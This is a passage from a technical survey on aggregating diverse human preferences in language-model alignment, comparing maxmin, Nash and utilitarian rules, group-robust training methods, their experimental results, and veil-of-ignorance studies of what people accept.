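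Halpern and colleagues describe two proofs that one comparison per annotator is not enough to choose between such responses on egalitarian grounds. One, by Chidambaram and colleagues, covers people who choose with Bradley-Terry noise. The other, by Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, covers people who always choose the response they prefer. Adding more annotators who each make one comparison does not help, because the two populations would still produce the same percentages. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* has a related result about training methods that minimize an average loss, as ordinary reward modeling does. Without information about the annotators, these methods cannot reliably estimate how much a reward difference varies from person to person.

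In the three-option example from Zhong and colleagues, two equal groups value the options at (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). Without group labels, every comparison is tied, so training on unlimited data would leave the reference model's behavior unchanged. With limited data, a few chance votes could put the first or third option ahead. A weak KL penalty would then let the policy move almost entirely to that option, leaving the other group with almost nothing.

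Apparent disagreement is also ambiguous when annotators must choose between two responses. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) points out that it may come from lasting differences between people, from people who would have chosen neither response if they could, or from both. Letting annotators declare a tie would help separate these cases.

### What a second comparison adds

A developer can distinguish an indifferent population from an evenly divided one by asking everyone the same question twice. The overall vote is tied in both populations, but individuals repeat their answers at different rates. If the noise in each answer is independent, indifferent people give the same answer both times half the time, while people with a three-point preference do so about 91% of the time, whichever response they prefer.

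The pattern can be hard to detect when preferences are weak. In the three-option example, the developer could ask each person to compare the compromise with each extreme. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, both answers would favor the same extreme about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if everyone were indifferent. Detecting that difference with reasonable confidence takes more than 1,000 annotators.

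Ge and colleagues study what a developer can learn in general. Each person has a list of $d$ weights, $\theta$, and a response with features $\phi$ is worth $\theta \cdot \phi$ to them. In each comparison, the developer asks a person whether $\theta \cdot q$ is positive, where $q$ is the difference between two responses' features. If the developer asks about random directions $q$ and averages those to which the person answers yes, the result points in the direction of $\theta$. The developer can therefore learn the population's average weights, which are all the utilitarian sum requires, by asking many people one question each.

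A rule that accounts for inequality also needs to know how the weights vary. For a response with features $\phi$, the variance of people's rewards is

$$\phi^\top\,\mathbb{E}[\theta\theta^\top]\,\phi - \big(\mathbb{E}[\theta]\cdot\phi\big)^2$$

and two questions to each person supply the missing term:

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta\theta^\top] = \frac{1}{c_d^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\text{yes to both } q_1 \text{ and } q_2\}\; q_1 q_2^\top\big]$$

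Here $c_d$ is a known constant that depends on the number of features.

A developer can then maximize the average reward minus some multiple of its standard deviation. In the running example, this rule chooses A if the multiple is below 0.2, B if between 0.2 and 0.5, and C if above 0.5. The multiple should stay below 1, because above that the rule would prefer (4, 4) to (10, 4), even though the second is better for one group and no worse for the other.

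Gölz and colleagues proved that one comparison per user can't guarantee the highest sum, which may seem to conflict with Ge and colleagues' result for the average. Ge and colleagues get that result by assuming that everyone's weight vector has the same length, so nobody cares more than anyone else overall. They also assume that the developer can ask about every direction, whereas Gölz and colleagues start from a fixed set of responses. To ask such questions with a real model, someone would have to generate pairs of answers that differ in exactly the chosen direction.

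Two comparisons per person are enough in principle to optimize any rule, but the amount of data required can be impractical. Halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many people for the average and sixteen times as many for the version with the standard deviation. The Nash rule requires finer details of the distribution. If the highest reward is 100 times the lowest, Ge and colleagues' method needs the averages of all products of up to ten weights to estimate the mean logarithm of rewards to within about 0.11. Even for products of four weights, their bound for two comparisons per person grows as $(d+1)^{14}$, which is about $10^{28}$ with $d = 100$ features. With four comparisons per person, it grows only as $d^2$. Maxmin is harder still, because little can be learned from averages about the few people who are worst off.

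Other methods also collect more information from each person. One question about whether somebody strongly prefers a response can identify the whole distribution, though Ge and colleagues don't say how many people it would take. "Strongly" would have to mean the same to everyone, which again requires a common scale. Halpern and colleagues mention asking people to pick the best of three responses and recording how long they take to decide. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, Chidambaram and colleagues also argue for richer feedback than a choice between two responses.

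Reliable group labels serve much the same purpose as asking each person several questions, because they link the answers of people who share preferences. But if the groups are wrong, one comparison per person does not reveal the disagreement within them.

### Why maxmin is exposed to error

Even with the right groups, the group with the lowest estimated reward may only be the one whose reward was most underestimated. Suppose ten groups all get 4 points from a policy, and each estimate has a standard error of 1 point. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about 2.5 on average, so maxmin would prioritize a group that is no worse off than the others. It could also overlook a group that is worse off but whose reward was overestimated.

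Small groups are most likely to cause both mistakes. If a group supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons, its reward estimates have roughly ten times the standard error of the majority's. The head-count sum multiplies that group's error by 0.01, but maxmin can give the group all the weight, so everyone may get a policy that fits the noise in those 100 comparisons. The Nash rule also gives a large weight to a group whose estimated gain is close to zero.

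Caution about the estimates can make this worse. The pessimistic method of Zhong and colleagues scores policies by their lowest plausible rewards, which are further below the estimate when a group has little data. Under maxmin, a poorly measured group therefore looks worse off than it is.

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) repeated the film-review experiment with the minority making up between 1% and 20% of the data, to test how MaxMin-RLHF performs when the minority is small. The minority's scores fell as its share shrank, and the two groups came close to parity only when the minority reached about 20%, the share Chakraborty and colleagues had used in the original experiment.

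### Learning from other groups' data

The remedy that Mukherjee and colleagues propose is to let groups share part of a reward model. Each group's weights are a mixture of $K$ common patterns:

$$\theta_u = B w_u$$

Every group's comparisons help train $B$, which contains the patterns, and $w_u$ is group $u$'s own mixture of them. In practice, this adds one shared layer on top of the language model, followed by a separate output for each group. Training still maximizes the lowest reward among the groups.

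The comparison of the two methods used film reviews and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On GSM8K, the majority mostly wanted short solutions, while the minority mostly wanted solutions that use guiding questions. Scoring models and simple measures such as length were used in place of people. The table gives the minority's average score, with MaxMin-RLHF first and the shared method second. The win rates are against a maxmin policy trained on the true rewards, so 50% would mean equal performance.

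| Minority share | Film reviews, score | Mathematics, score | Mathematics, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 / **0.69** | 0.24 / **0.31** | 19.9% / **29.7%** |
| 5% | 0.63 / **0.69** | 0.14 / **0.29** | 4.9% / **25.3%** |
| 10% | 0.65 / **0.71** | 0.19 / **0.29** | 11.4% / **28.9%** |
| 15% | – | **0.32** / 0.28 | **30.5%** / 24.9% |
| 20% | 0.67 / **0.72** | **0.30** / 0.27 | **31.7%** / 22.8% |

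Both methods fell well short of the policy trained on the true rewards, which scored 0.81 on film reviews and 0.41 on mathematics. Sharing did better than separate models on film reviews at every minority size, but worse on mathematics once the minority reached 15%. On mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF also did better with a 1% minority than with 5% or 10%, which is hard to explain except by variation between training runs.

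The theory only partly explains these results. For every group, Mukherjee and colleagues state an error bound that shrinks as the whole dataset grows. But a group's mixture $w_u$ still has to be learned from that group's own comparisons, and the bound that Zhong and colleagues prove for a similar method includes a term for this. Both experiments had two groups, with two shared patterns for film reviews and sixteen for mathematics. Each group could therefore have used its own pattern, and the formula would then not have connected the groups. The benefit probably came from joint training pushing both groups toward common features.

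They also estimate how much extra data a developer needs to find the worst-off group. This amount grows with the fourth power of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ measures the gap in entropy, or spread, between that group's favorite policy and the next group's. The estimate relies on a claim that the worst-off group is always the one whose favorite policy is most spread out, which is false in general. A group that values two responses at 0 each has a more spread-out favorite policy than one that values them at −1 and −2, yet the second group is worse off. The fourth power is therefore doubtful, although finding the worst-off group does get harder as the groups' rewards get closer.

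### Guarantees for overlapping groups

A user may belong to several groups at once, such as newcomers, teenagers and children of nurses, and a developer may want to serve each of those groups well. Training a separate policy for every combination of $K$ groups could require up to $2^K$ policies, most of which would have hardly any training data.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) avoids this with a single policy that depends on the user's group memberships. Its algorithm keeps a candidate policy for each group and answers a user with a weighted mixture of the candidates for that user's groups. After each comparison, it moves those candidates toward the winning response and gives more weight to the ones that would have done better than the mixture. The final policy averages the mixtures from all rounds.

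With one comparison per user, the upper bound on every listed group's distortion approaches $D(\eta)$ as the dataset grows. This is the best possible guarantee that Gölz and colleagues found for the population as a whole. The method compares each group's outcome with that of the best fixed policy for that group, so it doesn't need to put different groups' rewards on one scale. The error for a group shrinks with the square root of the number of its members in the data. To reach the same error, a group with 1% of users therefore needs a dataset about 100 times as large as a group that includes all users, but adding more groups to the list requires little extra data.

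The choice of groups still matters. If nearly all members of a group share a favorite response and the KL limit allows the policy to choose it, the group's distortion approaches 1, which means almost no loss. If group membership gives no information about what people want, $D(\eta)$ remains the best possible guarantee. The guarantee covers only a group's average, so it doesn't protect the adult beginners unless someone lists them as a group.

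Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using six overlapping groups based on characteristics such as age and expertise. A second test used ratings of six answers to a science question, which a language model generated while playing different personas. The table shows the highest distortion in any group, averaged over many runs:

| Method | Coffee | Science answers |
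|---|---|---|
| Policy that uses group memberships | **1.08** | **1.07** |
| Same algorithm with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Random choice | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For coffee, choosing at random gave the worst-served group a better result than either method that learned one policy for everybody. Those methods raised the average reward but made several groups worse off. The researchers had already seen some of the coffee data when they chose the groups, which may have inflated their method's results. Much of its advantage also comes from giving different people different responses. That is reasonable for a personal assistant, but it doesn't show how to choose a single reply for a mixed group.

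### Choosing whose feedback to collect

A developer can also reduce errors by collecting more feedback from the people whose preferences are hardest to predict. Ding and colleagues start with a language model that guesses each person's choices from a profile, then decide which guesses to replace with real answers. They define person $i$'s utility $U_i$ as 1 minus the average squared error of the labels that represent that person. This utility measures how accurately the data describe someone, not how much they like the resulting policy, so a person whose preferences are perfectly recorded can still be outvoted.

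The method combines these utilities with a function from the same family as the power mean. The value of asking person $i$ about comparison $j$ is approximately

$$\frac{s_{ij}}{M}\; w_i\,\big(U_i + \varepsilon\big)^{\alpha - 1}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the expected error of the current guess, $M$ is the number of comparisons per person, $w_i$ is the person's weight and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. (Ding and colleagues write $\rho$ for the exponent $\alpha$.) With $\alpha = 1$, the method asks wherever an answer removes the most weighted error. Lower exponents favor people whom the data describe badly. Other language models supply the estimates of $s_{ij}$, since nobody knows the true answers beforehand.

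Ding and colleagues prove that maximizing average accuracy can leave a group with almost no accuracy, even if the budget is large enough to meet every group's requirements. Suitable group weights can prevent this. But in the experiments, doubling the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the people sent that tenth more than a third of the questions. With $\alpha = 1$, accuracy for the chosen tenth rose by 9 to 10 percentage points, while it fell somewhat on average and for the people whom the data described worst. Lowering $\alpha$ to −5 restored 1.2 to 1.5 points for the worst-described tenth.

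They then trained policies on the resulting data, with real answers for 20% of the comparisons and guesses for the rest. The policies' average improvement in predicting preferences was 75–86% of what real answers for every comparison would have brought. The "real" answers came from a dataset of synthetic personas, so actual people may be harder to predict.

The choice of weights and exponent mattered much less after training. In the two regions where Ding and colleagues varied them, each measure of the trained policy's accuracy changed by at most 0.13 percentage points across four settings. Choosing questions with their method instead of at random raised accuracy by at least 0.37 points. A developer with a limited budget would therefore have gained more accuracy by finding the comparisons that the model predicts incorrectly than by fine-tuning how much priority each person gets.

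## What protecting the lowest reward costs the others, and what people accept

Raising the lowest group's reward usually means lowering another group's. The cost is the average reward that a developer gives up for a higher minimum. In the running example, going from A to C raises the minimum from 1 to 4 and lowers the total from 11 to 8, so the average falls from 5.5 to 4. Each point added to the minimum costs half a point of average reward, but the first two points are much cheaper than the last:

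| Move | Rise in the minimum | Fall in the average | Average lost per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B to C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A to C | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

When a policy can randomize, each point added to the lowest reward takes at least as much reward from the other stakeholders as the point before it, because a developer can always start with the improvements that take the least from them. Under maxmin, the developer raises the lowest reward as far as possible, however much the others lose for the last point.

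### Fixing the floor or fixing the price

A developer can stop earlier by guaranteeing every group a floor $f$ and maximizing the total above it:

$$\max_\pi \sum_i V_i(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_i(\pi) \ge f \ \text{for every group } i$$

In the running example, a floor of 2 leads to an even lottery between A and B, worth (8.5, 2). A floor of 3 leads to B, and a floor of 4, the highest any policy can meet, leads to C. This compromise also avoids the most serious part of Harsanyi's objection, because a floor of 3.9 lets the developer choose a response worth (100, 3.9) over one worth (4, 4).

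Someone still has to set the reward floor, and using the same floor for every group requires reward levels that are comparable across groups. A developer can avoid that comparison by setting each group's floor at its own reward under the reference model, but this guarantees only that no group ends up worse off than under that model.

The alternative is to fix the price. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, propose a parameter $\chi$ between 0 and 1 that mixes the average with the worst case. Applied to rewards, their idea is to maximize

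$$(1-\chi)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i V_i(\pi) + \chi \min_i V_i(\pi)$$

With two equal groups, this is the same as the earlier rule of subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the average, so it also switches from A to B at $\chi = 0.2$ and from B to C at $\chi = 0.5$.

The two compromises behave differently when the options change. Suppose A were worth 20 points to the specialists instead of 10. With $\chi = 0.4$, the policy would switch from B to A, and the newcomers would drop from 3 points to 1. With a floor of 3, the policy would use A a third of the time and C otherwise, so the specialists would rise to 9.3 points and the newcomers would stay at 3. A floor is therefore the better choice when a group needs a certain level of service to use the model at all.

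### Group Robust Preference Optimization

Ramesh and colleagues designed Group Robust Preference Optimization to improve results for the worst-served group without training separate reward models. (It shares the initials GRPO with group relative policy optimization, an unrelated algorithm.) The method trains the model directly on comparisons and minimizes the highest group loss. After each comparison, it raises the weight of the group that supplied the comparison, by more if the loss was large, and then updates the model in proportion to that weight. Both steps correct for group size, so a group is not at a disadvantage just because it has less data.

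With the parameter $\chi$, the objective to minimize becomes

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g L_g + \chi \max_g L_g$$

where $L_g$ is group $g$'s average loss and $\mu_g$ is a weight that the developer chooses in advance. Every group then keeps at least a share $(1-\chi)\mu_g$ of the influence, however well the model already serves it. Ramesh and colleagues suggest this version because the pure worst-case objective can hurt average performance, but they leave the choice of $\chi$ to future work.

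The test on real opinions used Gemma-2B, a small language model, and survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, a country's most popular answer counted as the preferred response and another answer, picked at random, as the rejected one. Over five runs, the robust method lowered the highest group loss and raised the lowest group accuracy compared with the same training method without group weights. It did this by giving more weight to two countries on which the model already did badly before preference training.

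These results are weak evidence of what groups lose by sharing a policy, because every prompt named the country whose opinion the model had to predict, so the model could answer differently for Nigeria and Japan. Ramesh and colleagues prove that, in this setting, the worst-case and ordinary objectives produce the same policy if it can take any form, since each group gets its own best policy. In practice, then, the weights help a model with limited flexibility learn the harder groups better. The researchers expect no significant advantage from the worst-case objective when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn. In some of their simulations, one version of the method overfitted and had larger worst-case reward errors than ordinary training.

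### Countries that share one answer

Two studies are closer to the shared-policy problem. Both use federated training, where each group keeps its preference data private and sends the developer only scores for the model's answers. The prompts refer to "a typical group" without naming one, so a single answer has to serve every group.

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, had Gemma-2B rank the answers to survey questions and scored each ranking against the views of many countries. The worst-served country scored 0.47 out of 1 after training on the average score, 0.44 after training on the lowest score, and 0.45 after training on the highest. Since training on the highest score served that country about as well as training on the lowest, the countries probably disagree too little for this test to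 separate the rules. The researchers acknowledge that the survey may make agreement between groups unusually easy.

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, extended the comparison to three models and added a survey of US demographic groups. They also tested adaptive weights, which give more influence to groups with low scores so far. The table shows the average group score followed by the lowest group score on the ranking task:

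| Model and groups | Trained on the average | Trained on the minimum | Adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, countries | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | **0.511 / 0.461** |
| Llama-3.2-3B, countries | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | **0.536 / 0.487** |
| Qwen3-0.6B, countries | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | **0.442 / 0.429** |
| Gemma-2-2B, US groups | **0.518** / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / **0.315** |
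| Llama-3.2-3B, US groups | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / **0.294** | **0.499** / 0.285 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, US groups | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / **0.237** | **0.450** / 0.230 |

Training on the minimum gave a higher lowest score than training on the average in all six settings. In three of them it also lowered the average, sometimes by much more than it raised the lowest score. With Llama and the country data, the average fell by 0.075, more than five times the 0.014 gain in the lowest score.

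In the other three settings the average rose too, and adaptive weights produced a higher average than training on the average did in five of the six settings. In those five, training on the average therefore failed to find the policy with the highest average. Much of the difference between columns comes from how well each training run worked, so the table can't be used to tell how much average reward each rule gives up. Before any of this training, Gemma scored 0.434 for its worst-served country, higher than after training on either the average or the minimum.

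In a second task, the models predicted what share of each group would choose each answer. The lowest score was lower after training on the minimum than after training on the average in at least three of the six settings, though mostly by tiny amounts.

One reason may be where the minimum comes in. Both studies take it separately for each answer, whereas the maxmin rule averages each group's rewards first. The adaptive weights are closer to the maxmin rule in this respect. Srewa and colleagues keep a running average $h_g$ of each group's scores and set its weight in proportion to

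$$e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}$$

so a group whose average is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight. This pushes up the lowest *average* scores without ignoring the other groups. When all the scores are nearly equal, the method returns to equal weights. Its good results could therefore count in favor of a softened maxmin rule, even though the paper presents it as an alternative to training on the minimum.

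The groups in these studies are people, but the studies use a model's predictions of their survey answers in place of their actual preferences. The scores measure how well the policy describes a group's opinions, not how much the group would like the policy's answers. Neither study trains a model on the Nash product.

### When the "groups" are qualities

Many experiments that compare these rules use qualities such as helpfulness and brevity in place of groups of people. *MPO*, which mixes already trained policies, takes this approach. Its first test measured positive sentiment and conciseness in film reviews written by LLaMA 3.2-3B. The mixture gave sentiment a weight of 0.386 and scored better on the worst-case objective than six other fixed weightings. It also balanced the two qualities better than a model trained on a single pooled reward, which largely failed to produce positive reviews.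 The test did not include MaxMin-RLHF.

The test with three qualities did include it. The lowest win rates appeared earlier, and averaging the three win rates gives the cost of each method:

| Method | Average, $\beta = 0.1$ | Lowest, $\beta = 0.1$ | Average, $\beta = 0.5$ | Lowest, $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Soups | **53.5%** | 44.8% | 51.9% | 50.0% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 50.7% | 44.6% | 51.6% | 46.1% |
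| *MPO* | 51.2% | **46.3%** | **55.0%** | **53.1%** |

With the weaker penalty, *MPO* had a lowest win rate 1.5 points higher than that of Reward Soups, the equal mixture, but an average 2.4 points lower. With the stronger penalty, *MPO* did better than Reward Soups on both measures. MaxMin-RLHF did worse than Reward Soups on both measures at both settings, although its objective was to raise the minimum.

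Another of the paper's tests gives a more direct estimate of how much protecting the lowest reward reduces the others. The researchers left the helpfulness policy out of the mixture and measured the rewards again, in standard deviations above the original model. Helpfulness fell from 0.05 to −0.11, while harmlessness rose from 0.18 to 0.28 and humor from 0.19 to 0.29. Including the helpfulness policy therefore raised the lowest reward by 0.16 and lowered the average of the three by only about 0.01.

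*Projection Optimization* shows no trade-off between the minimum and the average. In both tests against MaxMin-RLHF described earlier, the method with the higher minimum also had the higher total (2.68 against 2.39 for harmlessness and humor, and 0.53 against 0.26 for harmlessness and helpfulness). The paper also tests two "groups", but each is a formula for combining the same two qualities. In seven of ten cases, the paper's method came closer than a variant of MaxMin-RLHF to satisfying both formulas.

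Experiments that balance qualities such as humor and helpfulness can test whether a training method reaches its intended balance, but not what one group of people loses when a developer protects another. Nobody is worse off merely because humor has the lowest score. A user may gladly give up some humor for a more helpful answer, and a developer can ask that user whether the exchange was worthwhile. But when specialists lose six points so that newcomers can gain three, no single person experiences both sides of the exchange. A low score for a quality also isn't unfair to anyone, so the main argument for maxmin doesn't apply to it.

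### Sums and products side by side

Fewer studies compare the sum directly with the Nash product, and the parties in them are usually not groups of people. *GTAlign* (2025) trains a language model on either a weighted sum of two welfare scores or a Cobb-Douglas function, which raises each score to a power and multiplies the results. The product led to the highest social welfare, with an average improvement of 7.2% across tasks. The two parties are the user and the model itself, so the result doesn't show how two groups of users would fare.

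*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) reports how much output simulated agents lose when researchers select the training method by Nash welfare instead of total reward. The loss depends heavily on the game:

- In Clean Up, the method with the highest total produced 1,405 apples, and the one with the highest Nash welfare produced 1,353. Nash welfare was 270 instead of 65, so a far more equal division cost less than 4% of the harvest.
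- In Escape Room with seven agents, the Nash choice reached 72% of the best possible total. A competing version produced more but left the poorest agent with a loss.
- In Commons Harvest, the Nash choice made some agents equal by reducing their harvest to that of a standard baseline.

The last case is a warning about judging policies by equality alone.

Protecting the lowest reward sometimes does not reduce the total. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests language models in strategic games, finds that the outcomes with the highest sum, the highest minimum and the highest Nash product are largely the same. The exception is Chicken, in which each player hopes the other will give way. In that game, mutual cooperation often has the same sum as an outcome in which only one player concedes, but it alone has the highest minimum and the highest Nash product.

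A guarantee that nobody becomes worse off also has a measurable price. Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization*, trained a simulated robot for two users with different preferences about its route. Their method moves probability from one outcome to another only if every user ranks the second at least as high. They compared it with training on a weighted sum of the users' true rewards and with self-play on their preferences. The table shows the change in each user's reward, in standard deviations of the original reward:

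| Method | User 1 | User 2 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of true rewards | 0.84 | −0.40 | 0.22 |
| Self-play | **1.80** | −0.22 | **0.79** |
| No user worse off | 0.62 | **0.44** | 0.53 |

Compared with self-play, the guarantee raised the lower user's result by 0.66 and lowered the average by 0.26. User 1 still gained, but only about a third as much. Farajzadeh and colleagues get their guarantee from rankings alone, without comparing the users' rewards. This also limits the method when people disagree. It could replace a bad answer with A, B or C, but never move from one of these three to another, because specialists and newcomers rank them in opposite orders.

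### What people choose when they don't know their place

Experiments can test how much of the total people are willing to give up. The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer ran such experiments in the 1980s and described the results in *Choosing Justice* (1992). Small groups of students discussed principles for distributing income and had to agree unanimously on one. They knew that each student's pay would then depend on an income drawn at random from a distribution that followed the chosen principle.

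The students could choose the highest income floor (Rawls's difference principle applied to income), the highest average, the highest average with a guaranteed floor, or the highest average with a limit on the gap between rich and poor. More than three quarters of the groups chose the average with a guaranteed floor, and hardly any chose the highest floor. Groups that wanted a guaranteed floor also had to agree on its size, so they had to decide how much average income to give up to protect the poorest.

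Neither maxmin nor the sum predicts this choice, although Rawls and Harsanyi both supported their theories by imagining what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance. They assumed idealized conditions, so the students' choices cannot refute either theory. But the result suggests that people find both pure rules too extreme when a compromise is available.

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to an AI assistant. Across five studies, 2,508 participants chose between two principles for an assistant that would help a group gather wood. Some group members had fields dense with trees and others had few trees. Under one principle, the assistant raised the group's total harvest, mainly by helping those with dense fields, and under the other it helped the worst-off.

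Participants who didn't know which field they would get chose to help the worst-off more often than participants who did. Attitudes to risk and political views did not adequately explain the difference. Those who chose without knowing their field also mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choice, and were more likely to keep that choice after learning their field, even when changing it would have benefited them.

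This is good evidence that many people would accept priority for the worst-off in an AI system. It is weaker evidence for maxmin, because participants had only two principles to choose from. Someone who preferred a guaranteed minimum or the Nash rule's compromise had to vote for one of the two extremes.

Veil-of-ignorance reasoning can also lead people to favor the larger total. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, asked people what they would want in a moral dilemma if they could turn out to be anyone affected. They later made more utilitarian choices about medical care, charitable donations and self-driving cars. The size of the sacrifice may explain part of the contrast with Weidinger and colleagues, since losing several lives to protect one person is a far greater loss than giving up some firewood. A veil of ignorance removes one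 source of bias, but people's choices behind it still depend on the options and what they would have to give up.

### Endorsing an answer or endorsing a rule

People can also judge the answers that a rule selects. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write statements that a divided group could support. Participants wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. The language model drafted several statements, and a reward model predicted how much each participant would like each one. A welfare function then ranked the drafts. It came from the power-mean family, which includes the sum, the Nash product and the minimum, and each of these could select a different statement.

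Participants preferred the best model's statements to those of a prompted language model more than 70% of the time, and to the best opinion written by a group member more than 65% of the time. The method also did better than a fine-tuned model without the final ranking step, so combining the predicted preferences helped. When the researchers secretly left some members' opinions out, those members were more likely to disagree with the result, so people can evidently notice when a compromise ignores them.

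The main results come from the utilitarian version. Participants judged only its statements, so liking them was not an endorsement of the sum as a rule, and a statement that nearly everyone likes would do well under all three rules. In 2024, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues developed the approach further in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, replacing the welfare function with an election method that uses only each person's predicted ranking. This avoids comparing the strength of different people's preferences. Participants preferred the resulting statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

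A company has a better claim to impose a default if its users would accept the rule behind it, but their approval does not make the rule fair. If 80% of participants vote for a rule that suits them, the majority can still override the minority, which the rule was supposed to prevent. Participants may also fail to foresee a rule's effects across millions of prompts, and their choices about income or firewood may not carry over to political or medical answers. Developers who want to rely on approval should therefore report it separately for each group, especially the group that the rule leaves worse off.

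It would also help to show people what they are choosing between. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, describe a method that builds a small portfolio of policies, so that at least one is close to the best under each of a wide range of rules. Decision-makers can then compare the policies directly without first committing to an exponent. In the running example, B alone does fairly well under all three rules, with 91% of the highest total, 75% of the highest minimum and the highest Nash product. Specialists and newcomers could compare its answers with those of A and C before voting on a rule.
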